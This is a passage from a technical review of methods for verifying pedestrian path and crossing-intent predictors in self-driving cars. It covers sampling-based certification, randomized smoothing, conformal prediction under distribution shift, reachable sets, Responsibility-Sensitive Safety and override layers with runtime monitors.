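Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TRAJPAC*, tested how much a forecast changes when every recorded position may be slightly wrong. Their forecasters take eight past positions, covering 3.2 seconds, and predict the next twelve, covering 4.8 seconds. Each coordinate could be off by up to 3 cm, both for the pedestrian and for the people nearby. They defined two properties:

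- label robustness, which requires the forecast to stay within 1 metre of the path the pedestrian really took;
- pure robustness, which requires it to stay within 0.5 metres of some forecast the model could make from the original positions.

Both distances are averages over the twelve predicted positions. Pure robustness is useful when the true path is unknown, but a forecaster that has it can still predict the wrong path.

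The tool, TrajPAC, treats the forecaster as a black box. It randomly draws K sets of perturbed positions, runs the forecaster on each and records the resulting distance. It then fits a linear formula that estimates the distance from the input coordinates, choosing the coefficients that minimize λ, the largest error on the samples. A linear formula's highest value over a box of inputs is easy to calculate. If that value plus λ is below the limit, TrajPAC certifies the case. If not, it looks for a real counterexample among the samples and at the input where the formula is highest.

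The number of samples must satisfy:

K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1)

The input has 2T(N + 1) coordinates, where T is the number of past steps and N is the number of neighbours. With ε and η both set to 0.01 and T = 8, K is about 4,300 samples for a lone pedestrian and 20,300 for one with five neighbours. The result is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that, with 99 per cent confidence, the formula is wrong by more than λ for at most 1 per cent of the perturbations.

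Zhang and colleagues tried four forecasters on fifteen recorded walks, three from each of five scenes:

| Forecaster | Average error, original positions | Walks with a label counterexample | Walks with a pure counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.43 m | at least 4 | at least 1 |
| MemoNet | 0.40 m | at least 2 | none found |
| AgentFormer | 0.39 m | at least 13 | at least 3 |
| MID | 0.30 m | at least 8 | at least 1 |

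AgentFormer was about as accurate as MemoNet on the original positions but far less robust, so measuring ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the difference. The results for some of the other walks were inconclusive. On one, the bound for Trajectron++ was 1.01 metres, just over the limit, although the worst sample was 0.86 metres off.

The MID row is not strictly comparable with the others because it is based on fewer samples. MID is a diffusion model, which builds a forecast by gradually removing noise, and 10,000 samples took about 20 hours. The researchers therefore used 4,000 samples to find the most important coordinates and 3,000 to refit their coefficients, compared with 20,000 to 30,000 and 12,000 for the other models. Under the study's rule for this two-stage method, 3,000 samples support only 9 refitted coefficients at the same ε and η, while 12,000 support 54. A formula with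 fewer free coefficients tends to follow the forecaster less closely.

These tests are also lenient, because they count only the closest of each model's 20 forecasts. A planner can't identify that forecast in advance.

TrajPAC's guarantee applies to tracking errors drawn uniformly from the 3 cm box, together with the forecaster's own randomness. Real tracking errors are unlikely to be uniform. For example, a tracker might shift a pedestrian's first four positions away from the road and the last four towards it, each by more than 2 cm, so that he seems to veer towards the kerb. Under uniform sampling, each shift has a one in six chance, so all eight occur together with probability (1/6)⁸, or about one in 1.7 million. The forecaster could therefore fail on every such input and still satisfy a guarantee that allows 1 per cent of exceptions.

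The linear formula covers this pattern, and it will be accurate there if the forecaster behaves almost linearly. Zhang and colleagues also used a standard attack on Trajectron++ and AgentFormer to search for counterexamples. They found none in the cases TrajPAC had certified, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that none exist.

### Noise added on purpose

Randomized smoothing changes the predictor. Engineers run the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and use the median or mean of the outputs as the new prediction. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to predicting pedestrians' paths.

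The bound comes from the overlap between the noisy inputs before and after an error. Suppose the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of σ, and the error moves the whole input by a distance of at most R. Any set that contains half of the noisy inputs before the error contains between Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) of those after it, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With R = 0.1 metres and σ = 0.2 metres, those limits are 31 and 69 per cent, so the median output after the error must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the outputs before it.

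R limits the combined error across all 18 coordinates of the track's nine observed positions. If every position is off by the same distance, that distance can be at most 3.3 cm.

The smoothed forecasters were slightly less accurate at the end of the 4.8-second forecast:

| Forecaster | Final error, original | Final error, smoothed | Average certified worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m |
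| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m |

Smoothing reduced accuracy by 2 to 8 per cent. The certified worst case is a bigger problem, because 2 metres can separate a person on the pavement from one in the car's lane. In about half of the cases, the certified range included another pedestrian's actual position. More noise narrows the range but makes the forecast less accurate, and with unlimited noise the forecaster would predict the same path for everyone. Bahari and colleagues found a better compromise by filtering the noisy tracks before forecasting. At a final error of 1.2 metres, the filter cut the average half-width of the range from 1.20 to 0.78 metres.

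The same method suits a crossing-intent predictor, whose output always lies between 0 and 1. If the average output over the noisy copies is p, the average after any error of size R or less lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ)

With R/σ = 0.5, an average output of 0.70 could fall to 0.51 and an average of 0.02 could rise to 0.06. If the car should brake at any probability above 1 per cent, the average output would have to be below 0.24 per cent to certify that no such error could push it over that threshold. Few pedestrians near a kerb would get an output that low.

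This guarantee covers noise that the engineers chose, so it needs no assumption about where the errors come from. The same bound applies to a tracking fault and a deliberate attack of the same size. Bahari and colleagues present this as an advantage over TrajPAC, whose linear formula depends on how the samples were drawn. They also call TrajPAC merely probabilistic, but their own published algorithm has a similar weakness, because the bound is exact for an infinite number of noisy copies and they used 100 without correcting for sampling error. The 69th-smallest of 100 outputs could easily be below the true 69th percentile. Using about the 78th instead would give 95 per cent confidence in that side of the bound, but would widen the range.

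Like a proof of stability, the bound does not compare the prediction with what the pedestrian does.

### Conformal prediction with 999 pedestrians

Conformal prediction compares a network's outputs with recorded outcomes and uses the comparison to turn a new output into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use in autonomous systems. The usual form is called split conformal prediction because engineers keep the training data separate from the calibration data.

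Suppose the developers of a trained crossing-intent predictor have clips of 999 pedestrians who were not in its training data, and they know whether each one crossed. They score the network's error on each clip as 1 minus the probability it assigned to what the pedestrian did. If the network gives a 0.7 probability of crossing, the score is 0.3 for a pedestrian who crosses and 0.7 for one who does not.

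The developers sort the scores and, for a 95 per cent guarantee, take the one at this rank:

(999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950

Suppose the 950th smallest score is 0.83. For each new pedestrian, the system keeps every answer that would have a score of 0.83 or less:

| Network's output | Answers kept |
|---|---|
| below 0.17 | "will not cross" |
| 0.17 to 0.83 | both |
| above 0.83 | "will cross" |

The set of answers kept will include the right one for at least 95 per cent of new pedestrians. This holds for any network, though a poor one will often leave both "will cross" and "will not cross" in the set.

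The proof depends on exchangeability, meaning that the scores would be just as likely to occur in any other order. If the new pedestrian's score is exchangeable with the other 999, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the chance that it is among the lowest 950 is 95 per cent. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. The developers should use one clip per person, because five overlapping clips of one man are not exchangeable with a clip of a stranger.

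The 95 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new pedestrians. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of the true rate for any one calibration set, which has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points in this case. Most sets of 999 would give between 93.6 and 96.3 per cent. A developer who wants to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at least 95 per cent can use a stricter rank, and one formula in the survey gives the 974th score instead of the 950th.

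The guarantee is also an average over crossers and non-crossers. If 28 per cent of pedestrians cross, as in PIE, and every error is a missed crosser, the system could miss 0.05/0.28, or 18 per cent, of the people who cross. The developers can avoid this by calibrating on crossers alone. With 999 crossers and a target of missing at most 1 per cent, they take the 990th smallest score. If that score is 0.97, the car should treat anyone with an output of 0.03 or more as a possible crosser.

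With K calibration cases, each a pedestrian who crossed, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/(K + 1). A target of 1 per cent needs at least 99 cases, and one in a million needs at least 999,999. As with the 3/n rule for failure-free encounters, establishing a very low failure rate takes many cases.

### A new city or a new way of driving

The guarantee from conformal prediction applies to the distribution that produced the calibration cases, and a new city changes that distribution. If people there step out with less warning, their scores will tend to be higher than the calibration scores, so a new score is no longer equally likely to take each rank.

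How much the guarantee can weaken depends on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two cities in the probability of any event. If this distance is 0.1 for the scores of crossers, a guaranteed miss rate of 1 per cent in the old city could become as much as 11 per cent in the new one. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, a 2025 paper, gives a more pessimistic formula for robots, which adds as much as 2d − d² to the rate for a distance d, so the limit here would be 20 per cent. Neither calculation is much use in advance, because nobody knows the distance before collecting data in the new city.

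*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) trained a pedestrian forecaster on four scenes and tested it on a fifth, holding out each of the five scenes in turn. It calibrated the predicted regions on half of the test data from the held-out scene, and they contained the true path 90.9 per cent of the time on average, against a target of 90 per cent. The experiment supports moving a trained network to a new place and recalibrating it there, but it doesn't test whether an old calibration still works.

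The same paper includes a harder test on driving data that calibrated only on road users moving below 5 metres per second. Coverage did not fall below the target for faster road users. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one kind of shift, and others can make predictions worse. The paper also states that the method needs exchangeability but not identical distributions. This is misleading, because exchangeable scores always have the same distribution, though they need not be independent.

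A change in how the car drives can break exchangeability, even if the car stays in the same city. Suppose engineers calibrate a predictor on video from a cautious car, find that its errors are small and let the car pass closer to people. Some pedestrians will now hurry or step back, unlike those in the calibration video. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. New calibration data lead to a new way of driving, which changes pedestrians' behaviour and makes the data out of date.

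### Repairs for distribution shift

Weighting corrects for a change in how often known situations occur. Suppose about 50 of the 999 calibration crossers crossed at night, but the car will operate in winter, when 30 per cent of crossings happen at night. Each night crosser counts as 0.30/0.05 = 6 people and each daytime crosser as about 0.74. The developers then choose the threshold from the weighted scores.

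This reweighting works only if people with similar inputs to the network are equally likely to cross in both seasons. Each night crosser now carries 0.6 per cent of the total weight, so a 1 per cent miss rate would depend on the one or two to whom the network gave the lowest probability of crossing. If the calibration set contained no night crossings, reweighting could not correct for their absence.

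Adaptive conformal prediction updates the threshold during use, making the system more cautious after it misses a crosser and slightly less cautious after a run of correct predictions. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) notes that the resulting guarantee is asymptotic: the average error rate over all time steps approaches the target as time goes to infinity. The guarantee therefore does not rule out many misses in a short period. A car with a 1 per cent target could miss ten crossers in a row on its first day in a new city and still meet the target over a thousand crossers if it missed none of the other 990.

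Shift-robust versions assume a limit on the change and widen the sets in advance. If the total variation distance is at most 0.005, developers who want a miss rate of 1 per cent can calibrate for 0.5 per cent by using the 995th score instead of the 990th. If the distance could be 0.01 or more, this correction leaves no allowance for misses in calibration, so the system has to treat everyone as a possible crosser. More specific assumptions about how behaviour changes can allow smaller corrections, but those assumptions also need evidence.

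When the car's own driving causes the shift, recent methods alternate between collecting data and changing how the car drives. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* combines this with a calibration designed to tolerate shifts. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny (2025) gives conditions under which the repeated adjustments converge. In simulations with two or three interacting agents, Binny's method improved success rates by up to 9.6 per cent over other conformal methods. Because the simulated agents follow programmed rules, these results do not establish how quickly the process would converge with real pedestrians.

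Physical tests are less common. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, used small camera-driven racing cars as well as simulations. Their system uses recent images to forecast whether the car will remain safe, and adapts to changed images without new labels. They report high accuracy and far fewer false positives under distribution shift. Keeping a model car on a track is much easier than driving on a street with people, but the test included real cameras and motion.

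### Checking a verified model in a new environment

Peper, Miao and colleagues (*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, 2025) calculate separately how safe a system is and how well that calculation applies in a new place. They first divide the possible states of the system into tiles and record how often its vision software makes each error in each tile. They use a range for each error probability because the records are finite. Model-checking software then finds the lowest chance of success possible with probabilities in those ranges.

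For the new environment, researchers collect fresh data and calculate how likely it is that the true error probabilities there still fall within the old ranges. The result combines a confidence level with a minimum success rate, such as "with 90 per cent confidence that the model applies here, the system succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time". If the new environment is very different, the confidence level falls and engineers know to distrust the success rate.

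In one simulation, an agent had to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using a noisy estimate of the target's position. The calculation guaranteed success rates of 69 to 84 per cent, depending on the starting point. The agent succeeded every time in the familiar environment, so the guarantee was very cautious. It also depended heavily on tile size. In one comparison, halving the tiles' width raised the guaranteed rate for the same agent from about 4 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

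The check on new environments gave these results:

| Environment | Datasets | Agent's success rate | Confidence that the model applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4 | 100% | 65–78% |
| Shifted | 10 | 2.5–51% | 0% |

The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the shifts were so large that a few test runs would have revealed them. The researchers excluded smaller shifts because they could not clearly label those environments as familiar or changed.

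Peper and colleagues also use the median over all tiles as their overall confidence figure, so it can be high even if the model is wrong in nearly half of them. Using the worst tile would be safer, and they describe their theorem as a guarantee for that most conservative version. They chose the median for the experiments because tiles with little data gave unstable results. In a model of street crossings, a tile for children at dusk would probably have little data too.

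The second simulation was of a car climbing a hill, and the method has not yet been tested on physical systems. The idea would be useful for a predictor moved from one city to another, because it involves measuring how closely the new streets match the old ones.

### From paths to crossing intent

TrajPAC's sampling method is easy to adapt to crossing prediction, since its linear formula can estimate a crossing score instead of a distance. For a predictor that uses only bounding boxes, with 64 input numbers, the same bound requires about 13,900 runs at 1 per cent error and 99 per cent confidence. Adding body pose raises that to about 129,000. Sixteen image crops would require nearly half a billion runs, unless the engineers fitted only the most important coefficients or reduced the change in the image to a few variables, such as the strength of fog.

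The numerical results from the forecasting studies do not apply to predicting whether a pedestrian will cross. The studies mostly used recordings of people walking in crowds, which contain little evidence about someone who waits at a kerb for a car to slow. An average path error of half a metre may also be harmless in the middle of a pavement, but near the kerb it may change whether the person is predicted to step into the road.

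Conformal prediction needs the least adaptation because every recorded encounter eventually provides a label, but published conformal guarantees for crossing-intent networks seem to be rare or absent. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, in which a network measures how unusual each input is compared with its training data. When the network declined to answer the most unusual 20 per cent of cases, accuracy on the rest rose by at most 0.4 percentage points, so the unusual inputs were mostly not the ones it got wrong. A score that reliably picked out errors would have raised accuracy much more. For example, a network that is right 90 per cent of the time would make no errors on the remaining cases if the 20 per cent it declined included all its mistakes.

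### Averages that hide failing regions

Like an accuracy score, a guarantee averaged over sampled inputs can hide a small region where the system always fails. Suppose developers calibrate on 999 crossers for a miss rate of at most 1 per cent, and the resulting system performs like this:

| Crossers | Share of all crossers | Miss rate | Misses per 100,000 crossers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children running out from behind vans | 0.5% | 100% | 500 |
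| Everyone else | 99.5% | 0.4% | 398 |
| All | 100% | 0.9% | 898 |

The guarantee is correct, but the system misses every child who runs out from behind a van. The calibration data may even have included such children. Among 999 crossers, there would be about five, all with very high scores. The threshold is the 990th score, which leaves nine above it, so all five can be missed without violating the guarantee.

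The average also gives a poor idea of the risk on a particular street. If vans park outside a school every afternoon, the car will repeatedly meet the situation in which the predictor fails. Similarly, a system certified as safe with a probability of 0.99 can still be unsafe on the current run, which is why Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) add a runtime monitor in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*.

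Developers can calibrate each group separately if they have thought of the group and have enough examples of it. A 1 per cent target requires at least 99 crossers per group, so calibrating every cell in the 972-cell grid of crossing situations would require at least 96,228 crossers, whereas PIE has 512.

Allowing a smaller share of exceptions also helps, but the number of samples needed grows quickly. To rule out a region where the model always fails, the allowed share must be smaller than that region's share of the inputs. For the tracking error that makes a lone pedestrian seem to veer towards the kerb, TrajPAC would have to allow fewer than one exception in 1.7 million, which requires about 73 million samples. At the speeds that Zhang and colleagues measured, checking a single recorded walk would take about 16 days for Trajectron++ and 16 years for MID.

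## Vehicle designs that stay safe when the prediction is wrong

Tests, proofs and statistical guarantees all leave some inputs on which a crossing-intent predictor may fail. Engineers can instead try to prove that the car's motion is safe whatever the predictor outputs. The proof relies on physical limits, such as how fast a person can move and how quickly the car can stop. On a busy street, a car that planned around those limits alone would have to slow almost to a halt, so practical designs also make assumptions about how pedestrians behave. The guarantee then holds only if those assumptions are true.

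### Everywhere a pedestrian could be

A reachable set contains every position a pedestrian could occupy at a given moment, within stated limits on their movement. If the car's planned path avoids the set at every moment, no pedestrian movement within those limits can cause a collision, however unlikely that movement is.

If the only limit is a top speed, the set is a circle whose radius grows with time. Koschi, Pek and colleagues, in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, add a limit on acceleration. A pedestrian who starts at position s with velocity v must be, after t seconds, within a distance of

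½at²

from the point s + vt, where a is the greatest acceleration. The top speed gives a second region, and the pedestrian must be in both. The default limits are 2 m/s, roughly the speed at which people change from walking to running, and 0.6 m/s².

A woman walking towards the road at 1.4 m/s would cover 3.9 metres in 2.8 seconds at constant speed. If she sped up or slowed down within the acceleration limit, she could cover anywhere from 1.6 to 6.3 metres, but the limit on her top speed reduces the maximum to 5.3 metres.

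Koschi and colleagues compared their sets with recordings of 11 walking pedestrians and found that the sets contained every recorded position up to two seconds ahead. But the measured starting speeds were uncertain by 0.2 to 1.5 m/s, and the method enlarges the sets to allow for this, which made them more likely to contain the recorded positions.

Nobody in that comparison ran. The software raises its limits only after it measures someone exceeding them. A child who stands still and then accelerates at 2 m/s² covers 4 metres in two seconds, while the default set for a stationary person extends only 1.2 metres, apart from allowances for body size and measurement error. A developer can choose higher limits, but this makes the sets larger.

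### How much room full caution needs

A car that responds after 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs this much distance and time to stop from speed v:

distance = 0.5v + v²/12

time = 0.5 + v/6

For a pedestrian who may move at 2 m/s in any direction, the results are:

| | 50 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking starts | 6.9 m | 4.2 m |
| Braking distance | 16.1 m | 5.8 m |
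| Total stopping distance | 23 m | 10 m |
| Time to stop | 2.8 s | 1.9 s |
| Distance the pedestrian can cover | 5.6 m | 3.8 m |

At 50 km/h, therefore, a pedestrian at the far end of the stopping distance may be in danger if they are within 5.6 metres of the car's path. The danger zone is narrower closer to the car, because the car gets there sooner. Even while braking, it reaches a point 12 metres ahead in 0.9 seconds, which gives a pedestrian time to cover only 1.8 metres.

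The same formula gives the highest speed at which the car can always stop before a person at the roadside could get in front of it:

| Person's distance from the car's path | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 5.6 m | 50 km/h |
| 4 m | 32 km/h |
| 3 m | 22 km/h |
| 2 m | 11 km/h |
| 1.5 m | 5 km/h |
| 1 m or less | 0 |

The last row is zero because a person can walk 1 metre in the half second before the brakes act. On a shopping street with people every few metres along a narrow pavement, the car would rarely exceed 11 km/h, and a kilometre would take more than five minutes instead of 72 seconds. If the planner also allowed the car to drive on past the person instead of stopping short, the car could go about twice as fast, but its speed limit would still fall to zero at 1 metre.

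Parked vehicles add to the problem because they may hide someone. If a van stands 1 metre from the car's path and the checker is designed to allow for a person waiting behind it, the car will not be able to pass at all. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, compute reachable sets for hidden road users too, but limit these to behaviour they consider acceptable in traffic.

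### Assuming that people follow the rules

Traffic rules offer one way out of the stalemate. Koschi and colleagues begin by assuming that pedestrians stay off the road except at crossings where they have priority. Anyone who steps onto the road elsewhere should stop as soon as possible, and anyone who still crosses should take the shortest route, within a corridor 2 metres wide. Where there is no usable pavement, people may walk up to 1 metre into the road.

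When a pedestrian breaks an assumption, the software drops that assumption for that person. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a prediction tool built on the same approach, then computes a larger set of positions the person could reach, which leaves the car less room to drive.

This makes a normal speed possible, but the warning may come late. The woman walking at 1.4 m/s needs 1.6 metres to stop if she slows at 0.6 m/s². If we ignore the width of her body and measurement error, her predicted set first extends into the road when she is 1.6 metres from it, about 1.2 seconds before she reaches it. A car at 50 km/h needs 2.8 seconds to stop. Unless she also has some distance to walk between the kerb and the car's path, safety depends on her obeying the rule.

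### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The proof in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) also depends on others behaving reasonably, but RSS specifies in more detail who is to blame when they don't. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to its logic, defines each rule as a condition that the car can check now, usually a safe distance, paired with a "proper response", usually braking, that keeps the car safe from then on.

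The rules for pedestrians first assign priority. On a residential street, the pedestrian has priority and cars must be ready to yield. On a fast road with a pavement, the car has priority and may assume that nobody will suddenly run into the road. At a crossing with lights, priority changes with the signal.

In one example, a pedestrian stands on a residential road. She may accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows to a stop at the same rate. She moves 25 centimetres in each phase, so the car must be able to stay 50 centimetres away from her.

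That is far less than the 5.6 metres in the worst-case calculation, because RSS assumes that she will notice the danger and stop. If she is looking at a phone, she might instead accelerate to 2 m/s and keep walking, covering 4.6 metres in the 2.8 seconds that a car at 50 km/h needs to stop.

In another example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a distance of roughly 15 metres for someone running at 10 km/h, but their stated parameters lead to only about 5 metres. An engineer who implements these rules should recalculate the distances rather than copy them from the examples.

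The limits of the guarantee are clearest when a pedestrian is waiting at a red light. The car may approach its green light at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If she steps out too late for the car to stop and it hits her, the car is not responsible under RSS. With the braking figures used above, a car travelling at 50 km/h would hit her at about 22 km/h if she stepped out 20 metres ahead of it, and at about 35 km/h if she stepped out 15 metres ahead.

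RSS does not permit the car to ignore the pedestrian. Another of its rules requires the car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. But *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that the goal is to guarantee that the car will not cause an accident, not that it will never be in one.

Complying with RSS can be very different from avoiding collisions. Fainekos (2023), in *Testing "it" in an open world assumption*, a talk about research at Toyota and elsewhere, reports 1,000 simulated driving tests in which 60 per cent broke the collision-avoidance requirement but only 23 per cent broke RSS. Since 19 tests broke RSS without an accident, roughly 390 of the 600 collisions involved no breach of it. A car could therefore comply perfectly with RSS and still hit people. The tests were built to challenge the car, so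 these shares don't measure how often collisions or breaches happen in ordinary traffic.

### A layer that checks every plan

Engineers can put these rules into an override layer, a separate program between the planner and the brakes. The planner, which may be a neural network, proposes a path for the next few seconds. The override layer computes where other road users could be and checks whether the path avoids those places. It also looks for a fallback, such as braking to a stop, that the car could still carry out safely from that path. If the path passes both checks, the car follows it and stores the fallback. If the next path fails either check, the car carries out the stored fallback.

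Because the car never starts a path without a verified way out, the planner can repeatedly propose bad paths without causing a collision, as long as the assumptions about the car and other people hold. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, using urban situations recorded in real traffic. Even when the planner ignored other road users, the simulated car executed only safe paths. They call this property "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others follow the traffic rules.

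This approach also avoids having to list every driving situation in advance. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, argue that such a list would be impractically long even if similar situations were grouped together. Their checker only has to verify the situation the car is in now.

Developers can retrain the planner or the crossing-intent network without repeating the proof, because the proof does not depend on either. In *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) rate formal methods better than simulation and road testing on the cost of verifying an update, but worst on realism, because a proof needs a simplified model of the car and the people around it. If ice reduces braking from 6 m/s² to 3 m/s², a car at 50 km/h needs 39 metres to stop, and a proof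 based on 23 metres no longer applies.

Computing speed is another practical concern. Pek notes that planners may revise their path 20 or more times a second, too often for earlier checking methods to keep up. Koschi and colleagues' method took 23 milliseconds per pedestrian on an ordinary processor. At 20 plans a second, handling two pedestrians one after the other would therefore take 46 of the 50 milliseconds between plans. Faster code, newer processors and parallel computation would help.

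*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) reports that field systems often use a similar arrangement, limiting learned methods to higher-level choices, such as which manoeuvre to make, and using conventional methods underneath as a safeguard. Waymo's path-checking layer plays a similar role, though the company has not published enough to show what the layer assumes about pedestrians.

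### Letting the predictor relax the caution

A crossing-intent predictor can make the checker less cautious. If it predicts that a pedestrian will stay on the pavement, the checker can remove the road from that person's reachable set.

In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023), Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues sorted pedestrian tracks from an intersection in Tianjin into modes such as "cross left", "cross straight" and "not crossing". For a new pedestrian, their method builds the reachable set only from earlier tracks in the same mode that started nearby and headed in a similar direction. In one scenario, the set's average area over nine seconds fell from 652 to 141 square metres for someone crossing to the right, and to 64 for someone crossing straight ahead.

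The smaller sets missed the pedestrian's true position about 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for the larger sets. Söderlund and colleagues prove that the set contains every possible position, but the proof assumes a correct mode classifier, correct labels and data that cover the full range of movement. They left the classifier to future work, and its mistakes would probably add to the misses. For illegal crossings, the method had too few tracks, or tracks that differed too much. In one scenario, the sets for that mode averaged 750 square metres, with a standard deviation of 2,242.

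Du, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, put an intent predictor and a checker into a small electric car. The predictor simulated 600 walkers, gave more weight to those that matched the pedestrian's measured positions, and chose the most likely of three intentions: crossing the car's path, or walking alongside it in either direction. The checker then took about 0.1 seconds to compute where the car could be over the next three seconds, and braked if that region met the pedestrian's predicted path.

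In an indoor test area, the car drove on when the pedestrian walked alongside and braked when the pedestrian crossed. But the checker allowed only for position errors around the most likely path, not for a wrongly predicted intention. If the system predicted "walking alongside" for someone who then crossed, the checker would check for a collision in the wrong place. Du and colleagues tested only correct predictions, and they acknowledge that a monitor matters most when predictions are wrong.

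Once the predictor can remove part of a reachable set, the absolute guarantee becomes a statistical one. The remaining risk per encounter is

(chance that the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop) × (chance that the predictor misses such a pedestrian)

If one in 10,000 pedestrians steps out too late and the predictor misses 1 per cent of them, the risk is one in a million per pedestrian. Conformal prediction could support the 1 per cent figure, but only for pedestrians like those in the calibration data. People who step out too late are unusual, and their crossings are probably harder to predict. If the predictor misses half of them, the risk rises to one in 20,000.

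Reducing speed can limit the harm without stopping traffic. If someone steps out 10 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 km/h can just stop in time, while one travelling at 50 km/h still hits them at about 45 km/h. A designer could therefore let the checker allow a higher speed when the predictor expects people on the pavement to stay there, but never more than 30 km/h.

### Letting the predictor only add caution

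Koschi and colleagues suggest using intention prediction to enlarge the reachable set, but never to shrink it. If a child is playing beside the road, the predictor could switch off the assumption that pedestrians keep to the pavement, even before the child does anything wrong. The set would then grow and the car would slow down.

| Design | A missed crosser | A false alarm | Basis of the guarantee |
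|---|---|---|---|
| Full worst case | no effect | no effect | limits on movement |
| Predictor may relax the checker | possible collision | slower journey | movement limits and the predictor |
| Predictor may only add caution | no worse than without it | slower journey | movement limits and traffic rules |

The last design is the easiest to defend, because no output of the network can invalidate the proof. Designers can also set the threshold for extra caution very low, since a false alarm usually only delays the car. However, the car must be able to make progress when the predictor adds no caution, so designers must still assume that most people on the pavement will stay there. That assumption carries the same risk as a predictor that mistakenly relaxes the car's caution, because someone expected to stay on the pavement may step into the road.

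Which design is safer depends on how often people break the rule and how well the predictor recognises them beforehand. An add-only predictor that catches half of the people who step out late reduces the risk by up to half compared with the traffic-rule checker alone. A predictor that relaxes a full worst-case checker and misses half of these people leaves about the same risk. But with the add-only design, the developer can claim a proof that holds for everyone who follows the rules, even if the predictor fails completely. When the predictor can relax the checker, its complete failure can remove the protection of people who are crossing lawfully.

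### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Designs that rely on the predictor need a way to detect when it is unreliable. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) includes monitoring during operation among the measures that safety-critical systems with learned components require, since testing before release cannot cover an open environment. Most runtime monitors use one of three signals.

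One is distance in feature space. As a network processes an input, its later layers turn it into a list of numbers, z. Engineers record these lists for the training data and calculate their average μ and covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together. The monitor then computes

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

For a single number, D is its distance from the average in standard deviations. A large D triggers an alarm. But the network may discard the unusual part of the input before it reaches these layers, so a strange scene can produce an ordinary z and trigger no alarm.

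An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. If five of them output crossing probabilities of 0.02, 0.40, 0.05, 0.70 and 0.03, their disagreement is a reason for caution, even though the average is only 0.24. Running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one. Networks trained on the same daytime footage can also all give the same wrong answer at night.

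Evidential networks, such as the crossing predictor TrEP, estimate how much evidence supports each answer. If the network outputs e₁ for crossing and e₂ for not crossing, then

probability of crossing = (e₁ + 1) / (e₁ + e₂ + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (e₁ + e₂ + 2)

With 49 units of evidence on each side, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.02, which suggests a familiar situation where about half of people cross. With no evidence on either side, the probability is still 0.5, but the uncertainty is 1. An ordinary network would output 0.5 in both cases. However, the amounts of evidence are also learned outputs, so they are not guaranteed to be small for an unfamiliar input.

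Ashayer and colleagues' crossing predictor made its errors mostly on ordinary inputs. Bensalem and colleagues' account of error helps explain why: part of a network's error comes from its design and training, and part comes from outcomes that the input does not determine. If a man standing at the kerb in good light suddenly changes his mind, the input may still be familiar, and a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs would then not flag it.

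When unfamiliar encounters are rare, even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms. For example, a monitor might catch 90 per cent of unfamiliar encounters and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of familiar ones. If 10 in every 10,000 encounters are unfamiliar, it catches 9 of them and raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are real.

No monitor can catch everything. One that never accepts an input is useless, and one that accepts some inputs will miss any new situation that produces those same inputs. For example, if a child on a scooter produces the same sequence of bounding boxes as an adult jogger, a monitor that sees only the boxes cannot tell them apart. There is also a numerical limit:

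detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + total variation distance

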